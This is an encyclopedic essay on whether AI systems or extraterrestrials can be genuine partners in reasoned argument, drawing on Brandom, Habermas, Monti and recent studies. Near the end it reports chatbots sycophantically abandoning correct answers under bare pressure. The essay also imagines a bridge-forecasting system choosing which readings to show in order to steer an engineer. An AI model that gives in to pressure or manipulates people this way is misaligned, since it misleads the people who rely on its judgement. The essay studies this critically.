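# Argument between unequal minds: whether a non-human intelligence can be a peer in dialogue, and what fairness requires

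## What counts as a peer, and how minds can be unequal

The problem of argument between unequal minds is whether a non-human intelligence, such as an artificial system or an extraterrestrial, could be a partner in reasoned argument with people, and what would make the argument fair if one side were far more able. Several fields are relevant. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask how much weight to give the opinion of someone who disagrees. Philosophers of language study what a speaker commits to by making a claim, and argumentation theorists study the rules of a good discussion. Computer scientists have proved results about how a weak party can check a strong one's work. Most of this research was originally about humans or mathematical abstractions, but artificial systems that converse in ordinary language have since given it practical cases.

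### Argument and other kinds of dialogue

"Argument" can mean a set of premises and a conclusion, or it can mean the activity of arguing. Being a peer in argument means being a peer in the activity, an exchange in which the parties support and challenge claims with reasons rather than threats, bargains or bare reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines the activity similarly and adds that it begins when someone who has made a claim is asked for reasons, or decides unprompted that the claim needs them. Asking a stranger the time does not start an argument, and neither does telling a friend about a holiday, unless the friend doubts some part of the story.

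In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types, according to the situation that starts them and the participants' goals. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the scheme, and a shortened version follows.

| Type | What starts it | Goal of the dialogue | What each party wants |
|---|---|---|---|
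| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best for oneself |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Increase knowledge and agreement | Find a proof, or destroy one |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Spread knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
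| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation | Win in the eyes of onlookers |

Argument belongs mainly to persuasion dialogue, though it is also common in inquiry and deliberation. Negotiation can sound similar, but a commitment in a negotiation is a concession of goods or services, not a claim that something is true. "I'll take your price if you deliver by Friday" gives no reason to think the price is right. Information-seeking is one-sided by design. A tourist asks a shopkeeper the way to the station, hears the answer and leaves. Walton and Macagno treat instruction as a subtype of information-seeking, meant to turn the layman into an expert. A pupil may ask why, but a lesson can succeed even if the teacher never has to reconsider anything.

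Real conversations shift from one type of dialogue to another. In one of Walton and Macagno's examples, a contractor proposes foundations two feet deep where the owner of the house expected five. The contractor points out that he gave way over the steel girders for the roof, so it is now the owner's turn. The owner refuses to trade and asks about government specifications, the foundations of nearby buildings and the earthquake risk. Walton and Macagno count this as a legitimate shift from negotiation to information-seeking, because the answers allow the negotiation to move on. The contractor's appeal to his earlier concession may be fair in a negotiation, but it has no bearing on whether foundations two feet deep will support the house.

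An argument does not become a consultation just because the parties are unequal. One party to a persuasion dialogue may behave as an expert, and Walton and Krabbe regarded this asymmetry as a "flavour" that does not change the dialogue's goal. The less expert party can still dispute the expert's claims.

### Three senses of "peer"

A peer in argument may be an equal in standing, meaning someone whose claims count as their own, who may be asked to defend them, and who may ask the same of others. Jürgen Habermas and Robert Brandom, among others, dispute what standing requires. Epistemologists use "epistemic peer" for someone as likely as you are to be right about the question in dispute, though they differ over the exact definition. In a debating hall, a peer is an opponent who is equally able to win, whether or not they are right.

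A person can have some of these without the others. Suppose a child tells her parents that the ice on a pond will hold her weight. She has standing, because the claim is hers and she and her parents can ask each other for reasons. But she knows little about ice, is much less likely than they are to be right, and will probably lose the argument.

A good barometer may predict tomorrow's weather better than anyone in the house, but nobody can ask it to defend the reading. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information, and tied the concept of knowledge to informants only. Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* develops the contrast with the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their day by his regular habits. If Kant had overslept, their complaint would have been like one about a slow clock. But a neighbour who asked him the time and got a careless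 or lying answer could have resented it, because she had trusted him and he had let her down. The same man can therefore be an informant to one person and a mere source of information to another.

It is disputed whether artificial systems belong with the barometer. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that these systems are a novel case and could be both "scientific instrument" and "expert". But their argument is about authority and trust, and something could deserve both on a question without being answerable for what it asserts.

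The Sophists, the travelling teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, have long been accused of arguing well without a matching grasp of the truth. On a common reading of Plato, they aimed only at persuasion, while the philosophers aimed at truth. That may be unfair to them, and a philosopher in Athens needed to persuade people too. Still, it is easy to imagine a brilliant sophist who could out-argue most people but was usually wrong, and so was a poor guide to almost anything.

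A recent experiment suggests that argumentative strength takes more than one form. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine set-ups of three large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Software recorded each debater's commitments, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, more than 3,000 people recruited online compared excerpts for persuasiveness, and they rated all nine model set-ups above every student. Under the formal rules, however, a student came first out of the 22 debaters, the set-up rated most persuasive came thirteenth, and the student rated least persuasive came tenth.

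Neither ranking measures who was right. The formal result depends on which model conceded, and each model judged for itself whether it had, so a model that was merely obliging could lose a debate it should have won. The study was also exploratory, with no significance tests, and GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium are now old models. But in these debates, seeming strong to an audience and holding a position under questioning did not go together, so an opponent might be someone's equal at one and not at the other.

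The ambiguity of "peer" confuses the dispute about scientific peer review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report on AAAI-26, a large AI conference where an AI system wrote a clearly labelled review of every paper that reached full review. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated these reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but also thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, holds that besides detecting errors, a peer inhabits the same argumentative world as the author, can be questioned and persuaded, and can be embarrassed to be wrong.

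The survey's findings and Bhardwaj's objection could both be correct. The survey is only indirect evidence of how likely the system is to be right about a paper's faults, because it collected opinions from people who chose to reply and did not count errors. Bhardwaj's objection is about standing, so even a perfect record of catching errors would not answer it. How likely a system is to be right also depends on the question, since it can be better than a human at checking the algebra but worse at judging whether the paper matters. Among the reviewers and committee members in the survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

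### Ways of being unequal

Two parties can differ in at least seven respects that affect how an argument between them goes.

- Information: one party has evidence that the other lacks. Sanjay Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, expected artificial debaters to have this advantage over people on a vast scale.
- Reasoning power: from the same evidence, one party can draw conclusions that the other cannot reach or cannot follow. Formal models of argument often assume unlimited resources for this, as Modgil points out, and no real arguer has them.
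- Speed: the AAAI system finished its reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a live exchange a fast party can raise objections more quickly than a slow one can consider them.
- Memory: showing that an opponent has contradicted himself is a standard Socratic move, and it depends on recalling what he granted an hour ago.
- Knowledge of the other party: a debater who can predict what an opponent believes and how she will reply can choose each move accordingly. Computer scientists study such predictions under the name of opponent models.
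- Control of the agenda: somebody settles which question is under discussion, in what order the points come up and when the talking stops. Somebody may also settle what counts as a good argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tempest Henning's work on argumentative practices common among African Americans, which outsiders tend to perceive as hostile or irrational.
- Power to act on the outcome: a deliberation can end with a decision by an authority, whether or not anyone else agrees. The AAAI system had no such power. Its reviews carried no scores or recommendations, and only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

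These inequalities affect peerhood differently. More information and better reasoning usually make a party both more likely to be right and harder to beat, so a win by that party is some evidence for its view. Knowledge of the opponent mostly just makes a party harder to beat. Knowing that a man hates to look foolish in front of his colleagues helps to win him over, but it doesn't help to find out whether his theory is true. Control of the agenda and power over the outcome can decide a matter even when the weaker arguer holds them. None of the seven removes anyone's standing by definition, but a party who never has time to reply, or whose reply cannot change anything, has little more than nominal standing.

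### Non-human parties

Animals, the most familiar non-human minds, are not known to argue. Many of them communicate, and vervet monkeys even give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but arguing would take something like one monkey questioning the grounds for a call and another supplying them. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed, in work that Modgil summarises, that human reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange, because listeners needed protection against being misled and speakers needed a way to persuade wary listeners. If they are right, a species could be intelligent in many ways and still not argue, because it never faced the same problems in the same form.

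Extraterrestrials are so far only imagined. They are useful in philosophy because they might not share human interests, senses or habits of inference, and philosophers can imagine them with any level of ability.

The artificial systems that converse most fluently are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting the values to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. To produce text, the software picks a fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers then train the model to converse and carry out tasks by giving it examples of good answers, reinforcing replies that people prefer, and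 reinforcing correct solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. Many LLMs now write out long stretches of working before they answer. Some can also search the web or run code, as the AAAI system did.

An LLM is therefore an odd stranger, because it argues in familiar forms learned from human writing, though the process behind them may be quite unlike human thought. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven differences between human judgement and LLM output (grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value) and concludes that the process behind the output is not a form of judgement, even where the results are indistinguishable from human judgement. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses Habermas's principles to argue that chatbots are not proper communicative agents.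 If these critics are right, an LLM might argue well and be right as often as any expert, yet still lack standing.

### The cracked bridge

Suppose an inspection finds a crack in a main girder of a road bridge. The engineer in charge has climbed up to look at it and believes the bridge must close today. An artificial system, far more capable than she is at structural analysis, forecasts that the bridge can safely carry cars for another month, until a repair crew is free. The system has ten years of sensor readings and the records of thousands of similar bridges, and its past forecasts have been better than hers. A mistake in either direction could kill people, because the bridge may fall if it stays open, and closing it adds forty minutes to the ambulance route to the only hospital.

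The two could talk at length without arguing. If she asks for last winter's strain readings, she is seeking information, and if the system explains metal fatigue to her, it is teaching. If it offers to back her budget request in return for keeping the bridge open, it is bargaining. They begin to argue when she objects that the rust around the crack looks fresh and asks why the forecast doesn't account for it, and the system gives a reason that she can challenge. Their argument is part of a deliberation, because somebody has to decide by evening what happens to the traffic.

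Most of the inequalities favour the system. It can rerun its analysis in seconds, retrieve every remark she has made and perhaps predict which considerations will persuade her. It also selects which of several million readings she sees. Her advantages are that she has examined the crack from arm's length and that the closure order needs her signature.

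## Whether a non-human speaker can be held to what it says

If the bridge stayed open and fell, an inquiry would ask the engineer why she let the traffic through, and she would owe it an answer. The inquiry could ask the artificial system the same question and would probably get a fluent reply within seconds. Philosophers disagree about whether the system could take responsibility for its forecast in such a reply, or whether the reply would just be more output from an instrument.

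One approach is to look for intentions. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something when she intends to produce a belief in her audience by getting them to recognise that intention. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to form a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLM output has no meaning because meaning requires intentions that LLMs lack.

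Intentions may be too uncertain to settle the question. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, points out that fine-tuning and prompts arguably give a model goals of a sort, while research on humans suggests that many of the reasons people report are rationalisations after the fact. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, adds that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without Grice's nested intentions. Brandom and Habermas start instead with what speakers owe one another.

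### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, describes reasoned talk as a game of giving and asking for reasons, and works out its rules in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Making a claim in this game commits the speaker to it. Someone who says that it is raining may not go on to say that it is dry, and she has to accept whatever follows from its raining. She also needs to be entitled to the claim, perhaps because she has seen the wet tiles outside. Brandom (2018) describes this entitlement as "always potentially at issue", since somebody may ask for her grounds at any time.

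The system's forecast that the bridge can safely carry cars for another month looks like a move of this kind. If it is, the system is committed to the claims that cars can cross safely tonight and that the crack will stay within safe limits for a month. It can't also accept that the girder will probably fail in the next hard frost.

Each of the other participants keeps score, tracking what everyone has committed themselves to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. There is no official score, and each participant uses their own beliefs to work out what follows from a claim. The engineer believes that fresh rust means a crack has opened recently, so on her score the forecast conflicts with what she saw from arm's length, even if the system's output never mentioned rust.

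Speakers usually keep their entitlement until somebody gives a reason to doubt it, as the engineer does when she brings up the rust. The system can then no longer just repeat the forecast and has to defend or withdraw it. It might reply that inspectors scraped off the paint last week to see the crack better, that bare steel soon rusts in wet weather, and that the strain gauge readings on either side have hardly changed since spring. She could then ask when anyone last calibrated the gauges. If the system had no answer to the rust, it would have to give up the forecast or replace it with a more cautious one.

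Either speaker can challenge the other. If the system asks what entitles her to call the rust fresh, she has to produce a photograph or drop the remark. Losing entitlement to a claim is also different from being wrong. The system could fail to defend its forecast that the bridge will stand for a month, and the bridge could still stand for fifty years.

On Brandom's account, people who rely on what somebody told them can normally refer a challenge back to that person. Suppose the engineer passes the system's forecast on to the county council, and a councillor asks how she knows. She can refer the question to the system if it can respond. If the system is more like a barometer, she has to defend its reliability herself.

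Nothing so far mentions an inner life. Schlangen (2025), in a lecture on dialogue, quotes a passage in which Brandom treats commitments as social statuses, set up by practices "governing the taking and treating of individuals as committed". On the face of it, a machine could acquire such a status if people treated it as committed and it did what the practices required of it.

### Truth, rightness and sincerity

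The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a more demanding account. When the engineer says "We must close this bridge today", she raises three validity claims: that it is true that the girder is failing, that it is right for her to call for the closure, and that she is sincere. A listener can reject any of these while granting the others. The county's bridge surveyor might say that the crack is only in the paint. A hospital manager might accept the crack but object that she has no right to lengthen the ambulance route without consulting the hospital. A colleague might accept both points but suspect that she doesn't believe the bridge is in danger and only wants to protect herself from blame.

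The claim to truth relates the speaker to the objective world of things, the claim to rightness to the social world of relationships and norms, and the claim to sincerity to the speaker's own inner world. Liars depend on these claims too, since a lie works only on someone who expects the speaker to be truthful.

Habermas also contrasts communicative action with strategic action. In communicative action, people use speech to reach an understanding about such claims and coordinate what they do on that basis. In strategic action, a party has already fixed its goal and chooses whatever means will achieve it. The same sentence can serve either purpose. The bridge system might present the strain readings to the engineer because they bear on the question, or because its model of her predicts that showing them to her will keep the bridge open. She might not be able to tell which from the readings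 alone.

Richard Rorty disputed Habermas's view that speakers mean their claims to be universally valid. But someone could agree with Rorty on this and still accept the part of the theory that matters for machines, which is that a speaker needs these three relations to the world.

### Monti's case against chatbots

Habermas never discussed generative AI systematically. Paolo Monti extends Habermas's theory to it in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, and concludes that chatbots are "linguistic machines", which can perform communication without being communicative agents. Monti relies on Habermas's notion of a lifeworld, the shared background of experience, relationships and customs that people draw on whenever they talk. According to Monti, a chatbot lacks all three relations that support validity claims.

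Monti argues that a language model has no relation of its own to the objective world, because its factual statements derive statistically from the texts it learned from and it has no experience to check them against. This is plausible for a model that only continues text. It fits the bridge system less well, because that system has ten years of readings from the girders and can compare today's forecast with next week's strain. People also rely on second-hand knowledge. Children learn the word "electron" from textbooks, as Leighton notes, and never encounter an electron on its own. Monti could answer that receiving measurements is not the same as living somewhere, and the system will indeed never have to drive across the bridge. But its forecast can still be true or false, and the engineer can still challenge it.

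Monti argues that chatbots also lack the social relation, because judgements of what it is right to say depend on relationships among people who share a lifeworld as peers. This argument would be circular if it also used chatbots' failure to raise claims as evidence that they aren't peers. In a passage Monti quotes, Habermas describes people as gradually acquiring their status as members of a linguistic community through practice, which implies that any newcomer would begin without that status.

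Monti had partly anticipated this point in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024). He observed that LLMs learn from what Habermas calls the "objective mind", the stock of shared symbols and meanings that also forms individual human minds. He therefore thought the difference between human and machine looks subtler to a participant than to an outside observer, but he still concluded that LLMs' competence is derivative. Monti also recalled Habermas's worry that genetically modified people would be permanently unequal to their designers because the two could never exchange roles. Developers shape an LLM even more thoroughly. But a genetically modified person could presumably still make and defend claims, so having a designer seems to threaten equality more than the ability to speak.

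As for the inner world, Monti holds that speakers show their sincerity by acting consistently with the states they profess, and that LLMs have no subjective states to profess. That denial is more confident than the evidence allows, since nobody has a settled method for detecting subjective states in an artificial system. The kind of sincerity also matters. If the system said "I'm worried about that girder", the words might describe nothing. But the engineer mostly needs to know whether the system has held back readings that count against its forecast, and whether it uses the same forecast when it schedules the repair crew. She could check both in its records, and either check could expose a kind of insincerity.

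Monti also argues that an LLM lacks the self-reflection of communicative agents, who can question the norms they act on and revise them in light of reasons. An LLM follows guidelines that its developers impose and often don't disclose. If the developers ban certain words, Monti says, the chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or revise it.

That example treats several abilities as one. A chatbot can produce a case, sometimes a good one, against a rule it operates under, but it can't repeal the rule. A judge who thinks a statute unwise is in much the same position while she hears the case. But she can resign or campaign to change the law, and the parties can read the statute that binds her. The engineer may not be able to read the chatbot's instructions. If a hidden instruction forbade the system to recommend closing a bridge, her reasons would make no difference and she wouldn't know why.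 Monti has identified a serious defect here, but developers could partly repair it by publishing the instructions and not dictating the conclusion in them.

Monti infers from all this that there can be no reciprocity, since a chatbot may convince a person but can't be convinced in return, even if its output contains the words "you've convinced me". Whether models change their answers for good reasons is partly an empirical matter. Philosophically, the inference depends much more on the argument about self-reflection than on the three missing relations, because a party with a strange or second-hand relation to the world might still be open to persuasion. Monti allows that a chatbot that could show which sources its statements came from would come closer to reciprocity but still fall short.

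### Simulated assertion

Brandom's account, which looks more permissive, can also support denying that LLMs can be held to what they say. "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" uses it this way, and Sambrotta (2026) explains and defends that strategy in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. On this view, LLMs never enter the "space of reasons", the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's name for the domain in which people justify what they say.

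The argument depends on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to one, as traffic lights conform to the highway regulations without following them. Brandom calls the mistake of treating a rule as only a regularity in behaviour "regularism". In an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, a pupil adds two correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. His behaviour still fits a regularity, though not the one his teacher had in mind, so a regularity alone can't explain why he has made a mistake. An explicit rule wouldn't solve the problem, since he could misapply that as well and would need another rule for applying it. Brandom's solution is that correctness comes from a social practice in which people treat one another's performances as right or wrong.

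Children learn to speak among people who hold one another to what they say. A parent who corrects a child's claim treats the child as committed to it and answerable for it. An LLM, the argument continues, learns only which words tend to follow which. Fine-tuning adds feedback, but the norms the model acquires remain statistical. Its output may include reasons, replies to challenges and retractions on request, and still only simulate assertion, because no one has made a commitment.

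Part of this describes current training poorly. When developers reward a model for correct solutions to mathematical problems, it learns from whether its answers are right as well as from which words occur together. Sambrotta could accept this correction and reply that adjusting a system until it gives right answers is still different from treating it as having made a claim that can be criticised.

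The argument's larger internal difficulty is that if commitments are statuses people confer on one another, no description of the mechanism inside a speaker can settle whether the speaker has them. A physiologist could describe the engineer's remarks about the rust entirely in terms of nerve cells, and the description would not include the engineer's commitments. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, accordingly holds that the complexity of a neural network doesn't rule it out as a rational agent, and that an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons if it can give and ask for reasons.

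This doesn't mean that people can confer standing on anything they like. A village might treat a statue as having promised rain, and even scold it in a drought, but the statue would never ask the villagers to justify anything. Brandom's players keep score on each other, so any candidate must be able to track what others have claimed, notice conflicts, and respond differently to losing an exchange than to winning one. In Robinson and colleagues' debates, software did part of this for the models by keeping the official score.

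Other philosophers have tried to place chatbot output between assertion and noise. One proposal is that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like the early speech of a child who has only partly mastered the practice. Sambrotta rejects this, arguing that LLMs lack even a partial grasp of the relevant norms. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares conversation with a chatbot to make-believe. On this view, the outputs mean nothing when taken literally, but they are meaningful within the pretence, and people can use them to learn about the world. Sambrotta adopts the idea of make-believe and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to their content.

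The make-believe view works well for a user who chats to pass the time, but less well in the bridge case. The engineer can pretend that the system is accountable for its forecast, while the council needs to know who is actually accountable for it.

### Answerability and frameworks

Leighton thinks much of the disagreement comes from philosophers' different theories of meaning. Those who follow Grice will exclude LLMs on the grounds that they lack communicative intentions. Those who ground meaning in causal contact with things disagree about LLMs, because it's unclear whether a model can inherit that contact from the people who wrote its training texts. Those who ground meaning in biological function also disagree, about whether a designed function could ground meaning as an evolved one does.

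Yet the parties largely agree about what LLMs do. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model names the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that the question was about Paris, Texas, and the model names a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat instead. Everyone can see that this clears up the misunderstanding. Leighton therefore recommends asking in what sense LLMs take part in language, and why anyone wants to know, rather than whether they "really" speak.

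In argument, a participant has to be answerable for its claims, so meaningful or useful output isn't enough. Leighton argues that LLMs have norm-sensitivity, the capacity to adjust their output to the norms of conversation, but lack norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise its claims as its own and itself as bound by them. For example, an LLM that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia will apologise and switch to Canberra when a user corrects it, but it may name Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton calls such outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can work as commitments in a discussion, though the commitments belong to the humans involved.

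There is some tension in this position. Leighton refuses to make inner states a condition of taking part in language but makes reflexive self-consciousness a condition of responsibility, and a critic could ask why that requirement isn't just another optional framework. Leighton also says the gap is conceptual and that better training won't close it, but then limits the analysis to current architectures and traces the problem to a lack of stable mechanisms for keeping commitments, which sounds like something engineers could work on.

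Piwek reaches a similar verdict. He sees speaking as contributing to a social activity in which people care how their peers assess their contributions and help assess their peers' contributions. In July 2024, Piwek tested two chatbots by disputing their multiplication of large numbers. Google's Gemini gave way every time, even when the user was clearly wrong, and ChatGPT-4o kept offering to recompute. Neither behaved as if it cared about its own contribution.

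Those models are long out of date. Even if a new model held its ground, the test would show less today, because "caring" could mean either a feeling or a pattern of conduct. A speaker who cares in the second sense checks its work before asserting it, defends what it has good grounds for, and treats a successful challenge as a reason to be more careful next time. People usually judge one another's care by this kind of conduct. Piwek leaves it to future research to find out what must be added to automatic text generation to get speaking.

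### What it would take

Suppose the system forecasts on Monday that the bridge is safe for a month. On Thursday the engineer opens a new session, and the system says two weeks. If it has no access to Monday's forecast, it can't withdraw or explain it. Holding the system to its word therefore seems to require memory across conversations, which many systems now have to some degree. Leighton objects that a system can retrieve a statement without owning it. A model shown its earlier statement may repeat it or disown it, depending on what the context makes probable, without any pressure to resolve the inconsistency as its own.

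A speaker's own memory may matter less than this suggests. A man who forgets that he borrowed money still owes it. A government department answers for a letter it sent ten years ago, even if nobody there remembers it. In both cases, other people can point to a record, and an established practice requires somebody to deal with it. The bridge system could have something similar if it had to compare every new forecast with its previous ones and explain any difference. This might not amount to ownership in Leighton's sense, but it would let the engineer challenge a contradiction and get it resolved.

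A promise requires a speaker that can keep it, as well as a record. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this old point from speech act theory to LLM agents, whose abilities depend on their setup. The assurance "I'll watch the crack overnight" is empty if nothing runs between conversations, and "I'll remember that gauge four is faulty" is empty unless the software saves it. Computer scientists who model agents also distinguish what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. For example, a system may be able to promise a fresh analysis by noon, but it can't promise that the repair crew will turn up.

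A commitment also needs a holder, and who that is is less obvious with a model than with a human. Thousands of copies of one model can run at the same time. Suppose one copy tells the engineer that the bridge is safe, while another, working for the ambulance service, advises drivers to avoid it. Anyone keeping track of commitments has to know whether one speaker has contradicted itself or two speakers disagree. The same problem arises when a newer version replaces the model. The most practical candidate is probably the deployed service, with its name and records, since the engineer consults it and the council would look it up later. But someone has to adopt that convention, and the ambulance service would have to know about it.

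Schlangen says in his lecture that a commitment isn't one if nothing can happen when someone breaks it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also treat sanctions as essential in *AI assertion*. They argue that to assert, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition. One fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but still fails the second. In an account of sanctions that Löhr quotes from them in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that nothing can be bad for current systems, because they have no interests of their own.

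How much this matters depends on what sanctions are for. If they are meant to keep speakers reliable, a sanction would work on a system that lost the county's business after bad forecasts and whose developers then had to improve it. If they are meant to make the offender suffer, the sanction fails, because only the developers feel anything. The consequences in Schlangen's account range from causing mild annoyance through losing status to losing one's freedom, and loss of status matters most in an argument. The engineer can stop taking the system's word about rust, whether or not the system minds, but she can't make it sorry. *Beyond Bullshit*, a paper about chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots can offer only rote ones because they lack the capacities that a real apology requires.

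Many philosophers conclude that a human or a company, rather than the chatbot, must answer for what the chatbot says. As Löhr describes their position, the chatbot is a proxy through which a person or firm makes the assertion. This view suits simple purchases. For example, a customer who orders chocolate through a voice assistant and receives socks complains to the shop.

Löhr denies that this covers everything chatbots do. A future assistant might adapt to its owner over a year. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and his dinner is cold when he gets home. The manufacturer finds no defect, because the product still has to learn and the manufacturer had warned him in the manual that it would make mistakes. Löhr thinks neither the manufacturer nor anyone else is responsible for this particular broken promise. But a promise creates an obligation to the specific individual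 who receives it, so it is awkward if no one is responsible for breaking it. Either the assistant never promised anything or, as Löhr prefers, people need to broaden their notion of responsibility to include it.

The first half of that argument is weak. People are often responsible for things they could neither predict nor control, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites. A warning in a manual also needn't cancel the manufacturer's obligations. Leighton would divide responsibility among the developers who trained the system, the organisation that deployed it and the user who chose to rely on it.

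Löhr's point that these parties can't do everything a speaker does is stronger. Answering for a claim involves giving the reasons behind it when someone challenges it and bearing the consequences if it fails. The same human usually does both. At the bridge, the company that supplies the system could compensate the victims and publish a correction, but its director may not know why the forecast gave so little weight to the rust. The system may be able to explain that but unable to compensate anyone. Their combined answer could be enough for an inquiry, provided the explanation reflects how the system reached the forecast and the company accepts it as binding.

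Another possibility is to rely less on the speaker and more on public grounds. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes matters an AI system should assert or deny something only when it can present a certificate of entitlement that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". For the bridge forecast, the certificate might contain the strain readings, the assumptions about how cracks grow and the record of past forecasts. The engineer could then challenge the forecast without first deciding what sort of being produced it. But the certificate would only establish entitlement to make the forecast, and somebody would still have to acknowledge the forecast as theirs if the bridge fell.

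### Would an extraterrestrial do better?

An extraterrestrial might already have much of what LLMs are supposed to lack. Suppose one with a body, companions and needs of its own examines the girder and gives an opinion. It has perceived the crack, and it presumably has something at stake in its dealings with others. If people could work out what its claims implied and ruled out, they and the extraterrestrial could begin to keep score on each other.

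This case separates two conditions that Monti's argument closely links: being grounded in a lifeworld of one's own and sharing a lifeworld with the people one is talking to. The visitor meets the first but, on arrival, not the second. An LLM is nearly the reverse, since it has learned from an enormous record of human life but, according to Monti, has no life of its own to speak from. If a lifeworld of one's own is enough, only the visitor passes. If a shared one is essential, neither passes at first, although the visitor could gradually acquire it by settling nearby.

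The visitor might not be any easier to sanction. If it needed nothing from humans and planned to leave in the morning, it could give a careless opinion about the girder without facing any consequences. Even if it were scrupulous at home and had a reputation to protect there, the engineer couldn't hold it to what it told her. An LLM service under contract to the county would be easier to sanction, since the county could at least cancel the contract.

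Standing also requires recognition from the other side. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, raise the possibility that the visitor would not see people as intelligent. It might then treat the engineer's objection about the rust as humans treat a vervet monkey's alarm call, taking it as a useful sign of something nearby but seeing no need to reply.

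## Whether a machine changes its mind for reasons

Monti claims that a chatbot may convince people but never really changes its own mind. This is partly a claim about behaviour, so experimenters can test it. It concerns reason-responsiveness, the disposition to change one's view when given a good reason and to keep it when given none. The engineer could still hold a system without this disposition to its forecast, but arguing with it would be pointless.

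A system can fail to respond to reasons in two ways. It can give in to pressure without being given a reason, for example if the engineer says only that she doesn't like the forecast and the system at once recommends closing the bridge. It can also ignore a good reason, for example if she shows that gauge four, on which the forecast depends, came loose in August, and the system repeats that the bridge is safe for a month. Computer scientists call the first failure "sycophancy", though they also use the word for flattery.

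A single exchange seldom shows whether a model gives in too easily or is too stubborn. A model that keeps its answer may be stubborn or simply right, and one that changes it may have found a mistake or given in. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, and vary both whether the model's first answer is correct and whether the objection includes a reason. A model gives in if it drops a correct answer after an objection with no reason, and is stubborn if it keeps a wrong answer despite sound evidence. The right response is less clear when the first answer is wrong and the objection includes no reason, because such an objection justifies checking the answer but not changing it. Misleading evidence against a correct answer is also a hard case, because it might persuade a careful human too.

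### Both failures in the same models

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies the two clear-cut tests to four small open models. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. If a model answered correctly, the user's next message proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it answered wrongly, the next message supplied a reference note with evidence for the right answer.

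All four models showed both failures. Under pressure, they abandoned an average of 17% (Qwen3-8B) to 74% (Llama-3.2-3B) of their correct answers. Given the note, they corrected an average of 54% to 64% of their wrong ones. The rates varied widely by subject. Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 97% of its correct answers in fact-checking, and on common misconceptions no model corrected more than about 17% of its errors when given the note.

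Correction rates were also 7 to 15 points lower when the message presented the note's content as the user's own opinion. Giving the user's opinion somewhat less weight is sensible, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger's memory. But three of these models had abandoned about half or more of their correct answers in response to only a user's guess.

The pressure message named an alternative answer, so a model might have been following that suggestion rather than giving way to disagreement. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually combine suggestion with disagreement.

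Ma and colleagues trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure, but this often made them worse at using evidence. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 33 points less often on the fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its answers from the reference note 54 points less often. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The researchers also found that many of the same internal components were involved in both behaviours.

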